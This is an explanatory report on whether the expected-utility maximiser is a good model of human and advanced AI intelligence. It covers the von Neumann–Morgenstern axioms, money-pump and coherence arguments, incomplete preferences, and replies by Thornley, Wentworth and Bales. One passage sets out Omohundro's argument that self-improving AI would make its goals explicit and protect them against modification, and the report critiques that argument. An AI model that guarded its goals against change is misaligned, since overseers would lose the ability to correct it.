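# Is the Single-Objective Optimiser a Good Model of Human and General Intelligence?

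## The expected-utility agent and the claims made for it

In decision theory, an expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists have used this idealised agent as a model of consumers, philosophers as a standard of rational choice, and several writers on artificial intelligence as a picture of what a very capable machine would be like. People do not obviously resemble it. Evolution gave humans and other animals many drives, which conflict with each other, depend on circumstances and change over a lifetime. It is an open question whether the idealised agent nonetheless describes people, animals or capable minds in general, or at least what they tend towards.

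According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, John Stuart Mill described in 1844 a hypothetical person who seeks to maximise his own utility. William Jevons put this figure in mathematical form in 1871, and Frank Knight gave it perfect foresight in 1921. The modern version of this agent dates from the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economists Oskar Morgenstern and Paul Samuelson shifted the focus from how people reason to what they choose. An agent could now count as a maximiser if its choices met certain consistency conditions, however it made them.

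### Preferences and lotteries

A preference compares two options. In the usual notation, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B that it likes A strictly more, and A ∼ B that it is indifferent between them. Many economists treat a preference as only a disposition to choose one option over another, which an observer can infer from behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead think that a preference is a judgement that one option is better, and that this judgement explains the choice.

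A lottery is an option that leads to one of several outcomes with known probabilities. The lottery pA + (1−p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) illustrates expected monetary value with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility is calculated the same way, but it replaces the amounts of money with numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, since money is not all that matters in a decision.

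These utilities must do more than rank outcomes. Suppose one coin flip gives an outcome with utility 2 or 4, and another gives an outcome with utility 0 or 5. The first gamble has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if utilities only ranked the outcomes, we could replace the 5 with 10, and the second gamble would have the higher average, 5 against 3. Averaging makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, and the agent's preferences between lotteries give them that meaning.

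### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked what an agent's preferences over lotteries must be like for someone to represent them as maximising expected utility. Their answer consists of four conditions, here in the form that Bales uses, with p and q standing for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1:

- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two options.
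- Transitivity: for all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences line up in an order.
- Continuity: for all A, B and C, if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are a p and a q such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. The agent will give up the middling option for a good enough chance of the best one, and will keep it if the risk of the worst is high enough.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p. Mixing the same third option into both sides does not reverse a preference.

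The completeness axiom rules out preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither and a small improvement to one would not settle the choice. If the agent were indifferent, any improvement would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives a plausible example: someone might have no view about whether it is better for two more people in the world to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Completeness is a substantial demand if preferences are judgements, but it holds automatically if they are only dispositions to choose, because the agent will pick something.

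The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with intransitive preferences would accept one by one, but that leaves it with something it likes less than what it began with. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, the agent would accept some gamble with a small enough chance of it. Many people think they would not risk their life for $10 at any odds, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and crossing a street carries some chance of death.

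Under the independence axiom, the agent can ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. If two tickets both carry a 30 per cent chance of the same prize, that prize should not affect which ticket the agent takes. Many people break this axiom in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

### What the theorem proves

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u for which the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. In symbols, if lottery L gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

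EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. To find u(Bangkok), we ask the traveller what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, would be exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If the answer is three quarters, then u(Bangkok) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75. A ticket with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. This is below 0.75, so a traveller who satisfies the axioms will choose the certain trip to Bangkok over this ticket.

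The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, the new ticket is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and the traveller still keeps Bangkok. Any function of the form a·u + b, where a is positive, represents the same preferences, and no other function represents them through expected utility. Mathematicians therefore call u unique up to positive linear transformation. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, we can choose the zero point and the unit without changing the ratios between differences.

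It follows that no outcome has an absolute utility, and that the theorem gives no way to compare utilities between people. Two travellers might share every preference in the example even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

The result also holds only if an agent satisfies the axioms, and it is no evidence that any person, animal or machine does. It covers only cases where the probabilities are known. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit has to rely on her own estimate of the weather. For choices like hers, Leonard Savage proved a companion theorem in 1954. It shows that if an agent satisfies a longer list of axioms, the agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a set of subjective probabilities. The axioms constrain preferences only at a single time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on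 bounded rationality stresses, someone who prefers tea this year and coffee next year has changed his mind without violating any of them.

The theorem also doesn't show how the agent arrives at its choices. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, says that an agent who satisfies the axioms evaluates acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the "as if" in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. Setting aside options too large for the budget, Robert's spending must look as though he puts one price on a life, because otherwise he could save more people by moving money around. Yet he may find it taboo to think of such a price, and just adjust the budget until he can see no improvement. If he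 accepts every option below $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000 and meets nothing in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

### One function, many wants

The axioms allow an agent with a single objective to want many things, not only money or paperclips. Its utility function may give weight to food, friendship, honesty and the welfare of strangers. The objective is single because all of these trade off on one scale.

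*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates the point with fruit. Suppose Alice values an orange at 2 apples, a plum at 0.5 apples and a strawberry at 0.1 apples. She will trade four strawberries (worth 0.4 apples) for a plum (0.5), but she won't trade forty strawberries (4) for an orange and an apple (3). "Utility" is just a convenient name for the common unit, and Alice could do the same sums in apples. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he has not shown that utility is something separate that Alice should pursue instead of fruit.

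A utility function can also represent wants that vary with circumstances, provided the description of the outcomes includes those circumstances. Lemonade on a hot day and lemonade on a cold day may count as different outcomes with different utilities. A meal can likewise have different values for a hungry animal and a full one without inconsistency. Drives that conflict or depend on context are therefore not, by themselves, evidence against a utility function.

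If theorists may describe outcomes as finely as they like, they can make almost any pattern of choice fit expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes two responses. Some philosophers restrict which differences between outcomes an agent may reasonably care about, or rule out descriptions too complex to be worth using. Others accept that everyone's preferences fit the theory and treat it as a way of organising facts about desires and beliefs, rather than a test that an agent could pass or fail. To test the theory empirically, an experimenter therefore has to settle what counts as the same outcome before looking at the choices.

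### Three claims under one name

Calling an agent an expected-utility maximiser can mean that one utility function describes its choices, that it computes with a stored objective, or that it has one terminal goal that never changes. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The differences are easy to see in a chess-playing robot, the favourite example of Steve Omohundro, whose early papers on the motives of advanced AI did much to bring the idealised agent into that field.

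Someone watching the robot might find that every move it makes maximises a function with high values for wins and low values for losses. That is enough for the claim about description, whether the robot is a neural network, a search program or a book of memorised positions. Bales works with this weaker claim, reasoning that someone who wants to predict a system need not care whether it calculates expected utilities or only acts as though it did.

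The claim about a stored objective is that the robot's machinery contains a representation of how good each outcome is, which the robot uses when it decides. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a possible future AI of this kind, whose goals take the form of a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs. The paper distinguishes this design from that of reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximise the reward they expect to receive.

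The strongest of these claims is that the robot wants to win at chess, wants everything else only as a means to winning, and has no part that could revise this goal. Forum writers call such a mind a "wrapper-mind"; this report uses the term "fixed-goal agent".

Some of these claims can be true of an agent while others are false. A person might have well-ordered preferences at every moment of her life but quite different ones at twenty and at sixty. A utility function would then describe her at each age, but no fixed goal would describe her throughout. A program might store an explicit objective but compute with it so badly that its choices fit no utility function. Another might compute very well with an objective that weighs chess against draughts and a dozen other games, and so have no single terminal goal.

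Omohundro's own argument includes all three. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) he argues that self-improving systems will come to clarify their goals and represent them as economic utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, sets out the steps most clearly. Designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Once the system can foresee that later versions of itself will modify themselves further, it has a reason to make its present goals explicit, so that those modifications serve them. It then has a reason to protect the explicit goals, because the best way to maximise a given utility function is to keep maximising that one. Omohundro allows exceptions, such as an agent that adds a taste for costly retribution to its utility function and reveals the change to deter rivals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013),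 a paper on his website, repeats that such systems will have a drive to represent their utility functions explicitly. Each step needs premises about self-modification and foresight that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not contain.

### Four uses of the model

People also differ in whether they use the model to describe choices, predict them, judge them, or say where growing intelligence leads.

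A researcher who uses the model descriptively looks for a utility function that fits the choices an agent has made. Much of economics and a good deal of machine learning work this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods which train AI systems on human choices usually assume that those choices approximately maximise some reward or utility. The most common version of this assumption is "Boltzmann rationality", in which the probability that a person makes choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimum. A few mistakes do not refute such a model, but systematic ones count against it.

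To predict what an agent will do, we need a utility function that was derived independently of the choices being predicted, or at least one that carries over from old choices to new ones. Bales therefore separates two claims in the case for modelling advanced AI as a maximiser. One is that such systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility, and the other is that knowing this helps us to anticipate what they will do. The first could be true and the second false, for instance if nobody could tell which utility function a system was maximising.

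The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a standard for how an agent should choose from its use in classical economics to describe how people do choose. Economists often don't separate the two. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the foundations of economics, remarks that many of the field's generalisations about how people choose are also claims about how they ought to, whereas chemists don't make claims about how molecules ought to behave. If people break the independence axiom, the descriptive theory is wrong about them, but a defender of the norm can reply that they are making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality draws a parallel with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard for correct sums but don't describe how children add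 or guide how to teach them.

The claim about a limit appears mainly in the literature on AI. Omohundro argues that competitors in a market, or rival species in nature, put pressure only on the irrationalities they currently exploit, whereas a machine that could inspect and rewrite itself would look for every weakness and remove it unless that took too many resources. The limit of that process, he says, is the rational agent of economics. Yudkowsky qualifies the claim more. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and suggests that humans may be unable to see a powerful machine's remaining flaws, and would then do well to think of it as if it had coherent preferences. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also reasons about artificial agents with given final goals, holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal,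 and that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones.

A claim about a limit can be true even if present-day people, animals and machines are inconsistent, because it concerns the direction of change. Testing it would require finding out whether agents' choices come closer to the axioms as the agents grow more capable, and whether anything in that process causes the shift.

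## Do agents that break the axioms lose out?

Agents might follow the axioms more closely as they grow more capable, because breaking them leads to losses. If an agent's preferences sometimes lead it to throw away things it values, its designers have a reason to correct those preferences, and so does the agent, if it can change itself. Coherence arguments are meant to show that any agent that breaks the axioms will suffer losses of this kind.

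Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which tries to derive expected utility from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities", preferences that use up a system's resources without benefiting it. In one of his examples, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will keep taking taxis around the three cities, which uses up time and leaves them no better off.

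In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky makes the same point with the idea of a dominated strategy. One strategy dominates another if it does better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The first premise of the coherence argument is that any agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser will follow a dominated strategy in some situation. The second is that sufficiently advanced machines do not follow dominated strategies. If both are true, sufficiently advanced machines behave like expected-utility maximisers.

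### Paying to go in circles

The best-known support for the premise about dominated strategies is the money pump against cyclic preferences. Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay 1 to swap a slice for one she prefers. She starts with a slice of mushroom pizza and 100. She pays 1 to swap mushroom for pineapple, 1 to swap pineapple for onion, and 1 to swap onion for mushroom. She now has her original slice and 97. After thirty-three rounds she has the same slice and 1. No utility function fits her choices, since it would have to rank onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion.

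A customer who looks ahead may escape the pump. Suppose she knows that she will get exactly three offers and that trading stops as soon as she refuses one. She would accept the last offer, so accepting the onion would leave her with mushroom and 97. She would rather refuse it and keep pineapple and 99. So she pays 1 for the pineapple, a trade she likes, and then refuses the onion. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs more elaborate pumps designed to exploit agents that look ahead.

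Inconsistent exchange rates can do the same damage as cycles. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the fruit trader Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She gives 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is a loss of 3 apples for nothing. She is worse off as long as she values apples at all, however she values them relative to oranges.

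He also builds a pump against violations of independence, using a version of Allais's choices. Most people say they would take $1 million for certain over a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also say they would take a 45 per cent chance of $5 million over a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose a player with both preferences has a switch with two settings, A for the certain million and B for the 90 per cent gamble. The switch starts at A, and someone is about to flip a coin. On heads she gets nothing, and on tails she gets whatever the switch is set to. Before the flip, A gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million to the gamble and pays another penny to move the switch back to A, so she has spent two pennies and the switch is where it started.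 If the coin lands heads, she has spent one penny for nothing. Here too, a player who foresees that she will change her mind can leave the switch alone and keep her money.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that his essay contains no proofs, only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. For the mathematics, he points to results such as Cox's theorem and Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

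### What the cited theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, looked up these results and others that people cite for the same purpose. He concluded that there is no theorem showing that every agent whose preferences can't be represented by expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that an agent that breaks an axiom has no expected-utility representation, but it doesn't establish whether the agent loses anything. Savage's theorem and a related theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey have the same form. None of the three is about trades, exploitation or dominated strategies.

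Dutch book arguments do concern losses. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a net loss to whoever accepts all of them. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. A trader asks her for one apple in exchange for a promise of 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. She values the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts, and loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. The argument shows only that her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Someone whose degrees of belief obey those laws could still have preferential gaps, and then no utility function would represent her preferences. Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief.

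Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the coherence argument needs. It is about policies, which specify an action for each thing the agent might observe. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every possible circumstance a chance above zero. But the theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. In the comments below his post, Thornley explains where the proof fails without completeness. If the agent's preferences have gaps, no single number measures how good each result is, so a policy can't be represented as a list of numbers, one for each circumstance. The proof needs such lists because it draws a flat surface between the policies the agent could follow and the ones that would be better, and gets the probabilities from the slope of that surface.

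Thornley also finds the omission in Omohundro's paper. Omohundro argues against cycles and concludes that the agent's preferences form a complete ordering. But an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid cycles and still lack a complete ordering.

Several readers thought the title of the post was wrong. Oliver Habryka compared it to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting on the grounds that their assumptions sometimes fail. He added that nobody believes a powerful machine must satisfy the axioms in every situation, since it could break them in one that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent without an expected-utility representation pursues a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He didn't mind how others used the phrase "coherence theorem", provided they did not rely on a theorem that nobody has proved.

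Thornley is right that the theorems don't themselves show that an agent that breaks an axiom loses out. That takes a separate argument for each axiom. Money pumps are meant to provide these arguments, but they rely on assumptions about what the agent knows and how it plans. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if an agent with preferential gaps can avoid losing out, they don't show that it must satisfy those three axioms.

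### Why people may have preferential gaps

Philosophers often introduce gaps with a choice between careers. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), considers someone who could become either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose she has thought hard about both careers and prefers neither. She might still have no preference after learning that the law firm will pay £500 a year more, even though the raise makes the law job better than it was. In that case she is not just indifferent, because if she were, the raise would lead her to prefer law.

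Raz treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, where neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang thinks we can compare such options, and that they stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Completeness fails on either view, because it requires at least one of the options to be at least as good as the other.

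A sceptic can reply that the graduate does have a complete ranking and just doesn't know what it is. One commenter on Thornley's post argued this about a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and expected an advanced machine to keep thinking until it worked out which it valued more. More thought would remove any gaps in the ranking that come from ignorance, but it may not help someone who knows what both careers are like and finds that they offer different kinds of good. It might only confirm that nothing she cares about determines how much of one kind is worth a given amount of the other.

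Groups can also have incomplete preferences. Suppose a coalition prefers one proposal to another only when all its members do. If two members disagree about which proposal is better, the coalition has no preference, and a small concession to one member often won't resolve the disagreement. This is one reason some economists have developed versions of utility theory without the completeness axiom. In these versions, an agent or group has several utility functions instead of one, and it prefers one option to another only if that option scores higher on all of them.

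An agent with a gap still has to choose something, so an observer can easily mistake the gap for indifference or carelessness. The difference would show up over many choices. If A+ is a slightly better version of A, an agent with a gap might pick A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, but pick A+ over A every time. The commenter who wrote about the egg and the album thought such behaviour unnatural for an advanced machine. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will appear irrational to a system that learns from her choices, since she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. They point out that companies usually train chatbots on such forced choices between two answers, with no way for the person to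 report that she cannot compare them.

### A pump against gaps

Chang also suggested a money pump against agents with gaps, and Gustafsson develops it in his book. Suppose a graduate has an offer of a job abroad that pays £500 more than the usual salary. She prefers this to the same job at the usual salary. She has a preferential gap between the job abroad, with or without the extra £500, and a job at home.

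A recruiter offers to swap her better-paid job abroad for the job at home. She has no preference between them, so she may agree. He then offers to swap the job at home for the job abroad at the usual salary. She has no preference between these either, so she may agree again. She is now £500 worse off than if she had kept her original offer.

The graduate could refuse either exchange without going against any of her preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never take an option worse than one it turned down. Under this rule, she may still exchange the better-paid job abroad for the job at home, but she will then refuse the job abroad at the usual salary. She keeps the job at home, which is not worse than her original offer.

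Thornley shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work out what she would do later. Suppose she has turned down X, and the rule now leaves her with Y although she prefers Z. The rule can exclude Z only because X ≻ Z. Since Z ≻ Y, transitivity gives X ≻ Y, so Y and Z are both worse than X. By looking ahead, she would have seen this and not turned down X.

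A commenter found a flaw in the rule. Suppose the graduate turns down a secure job to join a start-up that looks more promising, but the start-up fails. The first employer then offers her the job again at slightly lower pay. She should accept, but the rule forbids it because this offer is worse than the one she turned down. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learnt nothing new about uncertain matters in the meantime.

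Sami Petersen worked out a formal version in which the agent compares whole plans before it begins, not just the options at each step. In the graduate's case, making both exchanges leads to the job abroad at the usual salary, while making neither leads to the same job with £500 more. So the agent rules out making both and keeps to one of the other plans. Petersen's result applies to sequences of choices of any size or complexity. It guarantees that the agent could not have done better given what it knew and valued, even if it was mistaken about the world.

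### Does the past matter?

Gustafsson anticipates this kind of escape. His argument depends on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. When the graduate holds the job at home and the recruiter offers her the job abroad at the usual salary, she has no preference between them. By separability, accepting cannot be irrational just because she once had a better offer. Yet making both exchanges is irrational, since it leaves her worse off than she needed to be. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. If accepting the job abroad is not the mistake, giving up the better-paid job must be. He concludes that a rational agent with gaps must keep an option whenever the alternative is to go on to a choice that might leave it with a worse version of that option.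 He uses this requirement to construct a stronger pump, in which the agent is rationally required to take each step towards the loss.

In a reply to Thornley on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson accepts that agents could remember what they turned down, but argues that they have no reason to care. Once the better-paid job has gone, no available option is better than the job abroad at the usual salary, so the agent has no reason not to take it. Gustafsson is also not persuaded by the fact that people do take past options into account, since many people may be irrational.

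This is a strong argument about what rationality requires, but a weaker one about how agents will behave. Many philosophers think that rational people should consider only the options still open to them, and the graduate would struggle to say what is wrong with a job she does not think worse than the one she has. But Thornley points out that to predict how advanced machines will behave, we would need to assume that their choices never depend on options they no longer have. A designer could build a machine that remembers what it has turned down, and this would benefit the machine by protecting it from the pump without making it act against any preference.

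The requirement that Gustafsson derives is also open to doubt. A commenter on Thornley's post gives the example of someone who has no preference between an apple and a banana. He can have a banana now or move on to a choice between an apple and a slightly bruised banana. Gustafsson's principle requires him to take the banana now, in case he later picks the bruised one. If the apple and the banana were exactly as good as each other, even a tiny chance of ending up with the bruised banana would be enough reason to do so. But if he cannot compare them, that chance does not decide the choice, and he can move on and just resolve not to pick the bruised banana.

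### Is an agent with a memory really incomplete?

Other critics accept that Thornley's rule works but doubt that an agent following it still has meaningful gaps in its preferences. Charlie Steiner distinguished what is inside such an agent from how it looks to an observer. Once it has chosen the job at home over the job abroad, it keeps acting consistently with that choice, so over a long enough time it may come to look like an agent with complete preferences. Another critic argued that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, so it makes no difference whether the agent had its ranking from the start or made it up as it went along.

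Thornley grants that after enough varied choices, the agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete. But this might take a very long time, or never happen, depending on which offers the agent receives. Even after choosing A over B, the agent may still lack a preference between A and a slightly better version of B, although it will not accept something worse than A that it could have avoided.

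He also argues that we must consider what the agent's preferences are about. Suppose someone pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If her preferences are about flavours, she is wasting her money and has a reason to stop. If they are about sequences of trades, she may be getting exactly what she wants. We have to decide what she cares about before a coherence argument can predict that she will change her behaviour. Once we have, we can observe gaps without looking at the agent's internal workings. Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function also depends on the freedom to redescribe outcomes.

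Yudkowsky raised a different objection, proposing to use any gap to complete a cycle of trades because an agent with no preference either way would not object. He also asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that steers the future, cannot be seen as a maximiser, and still avoids dominated strategies. Others replied that an agent with a gap may well object to a trade that it would not object to if it were indifferent. Thornley described an agent with a gap between B and both A and a worse version of A, and repeated that his rule would protect it. His example shows that such an agent is possible, but not that one could be as capable as a maximiser. His critics did not demonstrate that it could not.

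Bales, who defines preferences by how an agent is disposed to choose, suspects that the money pump against gaps in preferences does succeed for his purpose, which is to model what advanced systems will do. He says he cannot do justice to the issue in his paper, and he gives no argument.

Thornley's defence of gaps leaves transitivity less certain. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It starts with C, pays $1 for B and $1 for A, and then accepts $1 to go back to C, which leaves it $1 poorer than when it began. If instead it has a gap between A and C, it might pick C over A at the start, then pay $1 for B and another $1 for A, which it could have had for nothing. An agent that knows the offers in advance will take A straight away. But in his replies Thornley says he has become less convinced that we should assume this knowledge when predicting how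 machines will behave, and that there may be reason to expect advanced machines to have transitive preferences after all.

### Gains from closing a gap

An agent can also lose by failing to take what is on offer. John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, defended incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). He described an agent that prefers mushroom pizza when it has mushroom and anchovy when it has anchovy, and that trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This agent never pays to end up back where it started. In the graduate's position, it would keep the better-paid job abroad and ignore the recruiter.

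But suppose she starts with the job abroad at the usual salary. The recruiter offers to swap it for the job at home and, if she accepts, will then offer her the job abroad with £500 more. On Wentworth's old rule she refuses the job at home, because she does not prefer it, and so she never gets the better offer. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* centres on this difference between avoiding sure losses and taking sure gains. The speaker N thinks capable systems will do both, while J, who speaks for Wentworth, expects them only to avoid sure losses.

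Wentworth came round to N's view. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, and that an agent with such preferences can do better by its own standards if it completes them. Suppose an agent has two parts, one that cares about pay and one that cares about being near home. Each part has a utility function and can veto any change. One possible exchange would give the pay part 3 units of utility and take 1 from the home part, and another would take 1 from the pay part and give the home part 3. With vetoes, neither exchange happens. If the parts agree in advance to accept both, each gains 2. Even if only one of the exchanges will come up, and each is equally likely, each part expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 from the agreement.

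If an agent's parts agree to accept every exchange in which the total gains exceed the total losses, the agent will behave as though it maximised the sum of their utilities. It then has one utility function and no gaps in its preferences. On this view, an agent's many conflicting wants give it a reason to become something like an expected-utility maximiser.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the result depends on the veto rule, under which the agent considers one trade at a time and refuses it if any part objects. His own post had already noted this weakness in Wentworth's older rule. An agent that compares whole plans would see that taking the job at home could lead to the job abroad with £500 more, which is better than the job it has. It could end up with either of these jobs, and neither is worse than the one it started with.

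An agent that plans ahead can therefore take certain gains without closing its gaps. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still has some merit. Suppose the agent with two parts can choose any policy for accepting exchanges, including deciding by lottery. If no other policy would be better for one part and at least as good for the other, then its chosen policy maximises some weighted sum of the two utility functions. A commenter on Thornley's post similarly suggested that an agent with gaps behaves as if it picked a utility function at random before the game and then stuck to it. Thornley thought this was about right and said it roughly matched a known theorem.

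A careful agent with gaps in its preferences may look like a maximiser once it has settled on a plan, but its preferences don't determine which plan it settles on. The same graduate could reasonably choose a plan that favours pay or one that favours home, and an extra £500 need not change her mind. Knowing that she avoids waste is therefore not enough to predict her choices.

Having complete preferences would not protect her from every bad outcome either. Suppose she turns down the job abroad with £500 more because she expects an offer of £1,000 more, and then learns that she can have the job only at the usual salary or below. She ends up with less than she could have had. Thornley uses a similar case to argue that the fault lies in her beliefs about later offers, not in her preferences.

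### Is immunity worth the price?

Bales asks whether an advanced system would gain enough from obeying the axioms to make it worthwhile. He begins with continuity, for which he finds no money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but will not accept any risk of C, however small, for the chance of getting A instead of B. Given some further assumptions, this agent will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent or smaller. That may be unwise, but it is not a certain loss, because the agent gets the reduction in risk it pays for each time. Bales suggests that we could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or drop it and use a more permissive model.

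On the other axioms, the usual argument is that developers and markets will put great effort into making AI systems competent, and that being open to exploitation is a form of incompetence. Bales observes that successful institutions tolerate a good deal of exploitability. Many company boards, for example, decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice choose Z over X. The board's preferences form a cycle even though each member's are transitive. Boards face strong commercial pressure and still vote this way, presumably because the cycles seldom do much harm or because voting has other advantages. A board is not a single mind, so the comparison gives only limited support to a claim about machines, and Bales offers it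 as suggestive.

Bales argues that immunity to money pumps is less beneficial than it looks. A money pump does harm only if someone operates it, and that person would have to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade. Someone set on exploiting the agent could also use methods that satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against, such as a fraudster's false information, an employer's economic power, or an investor's superior knowledge of the market. An agent could also lose without being exploited, if events happened to present it with just the wrong series of choices, but Bales thinks that this would justify only limited protection.

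Making a system's preferences consistent also has drawbacks. The effort could instead go into improving its understanding of finance, which might protect it better. Exact consistency also takes computing power. Another drawback arises when an AI system helps to design its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor without this cycle must lack at least one of these preferences. If it preferred A to C, for instance, it would sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original system prefers C, so by its standards the successor would be paying to make things worse.

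A machine might not correct itself into a maximiser, because removing a cycle from its preferences means giving up something it wants, even if the change looks like pure improvement from outside. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the cycle would lead to a loss and how much the machine cares about the preference it would give up. The axioms and money pumps don't determine either.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits, but he does not estimate either. He mentions, but does not explore, the possibility that the balance could differ for a system whose rivals can read its code. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Bales, Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agency does not require expected-utility maximisation, and that engineers could build AI tools whose preferences are consistent within a task without fitting one overall utility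 function.

Bales accepts a weaker conclusion from coherence arguments, close to Katja Grace's view that they point to a force rather than a guaranteed result. He thinks the threat of loss will probably push advanced systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations that they meet often and where someone could exploit them.

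## Does having a utility function mean having one fixed goal?

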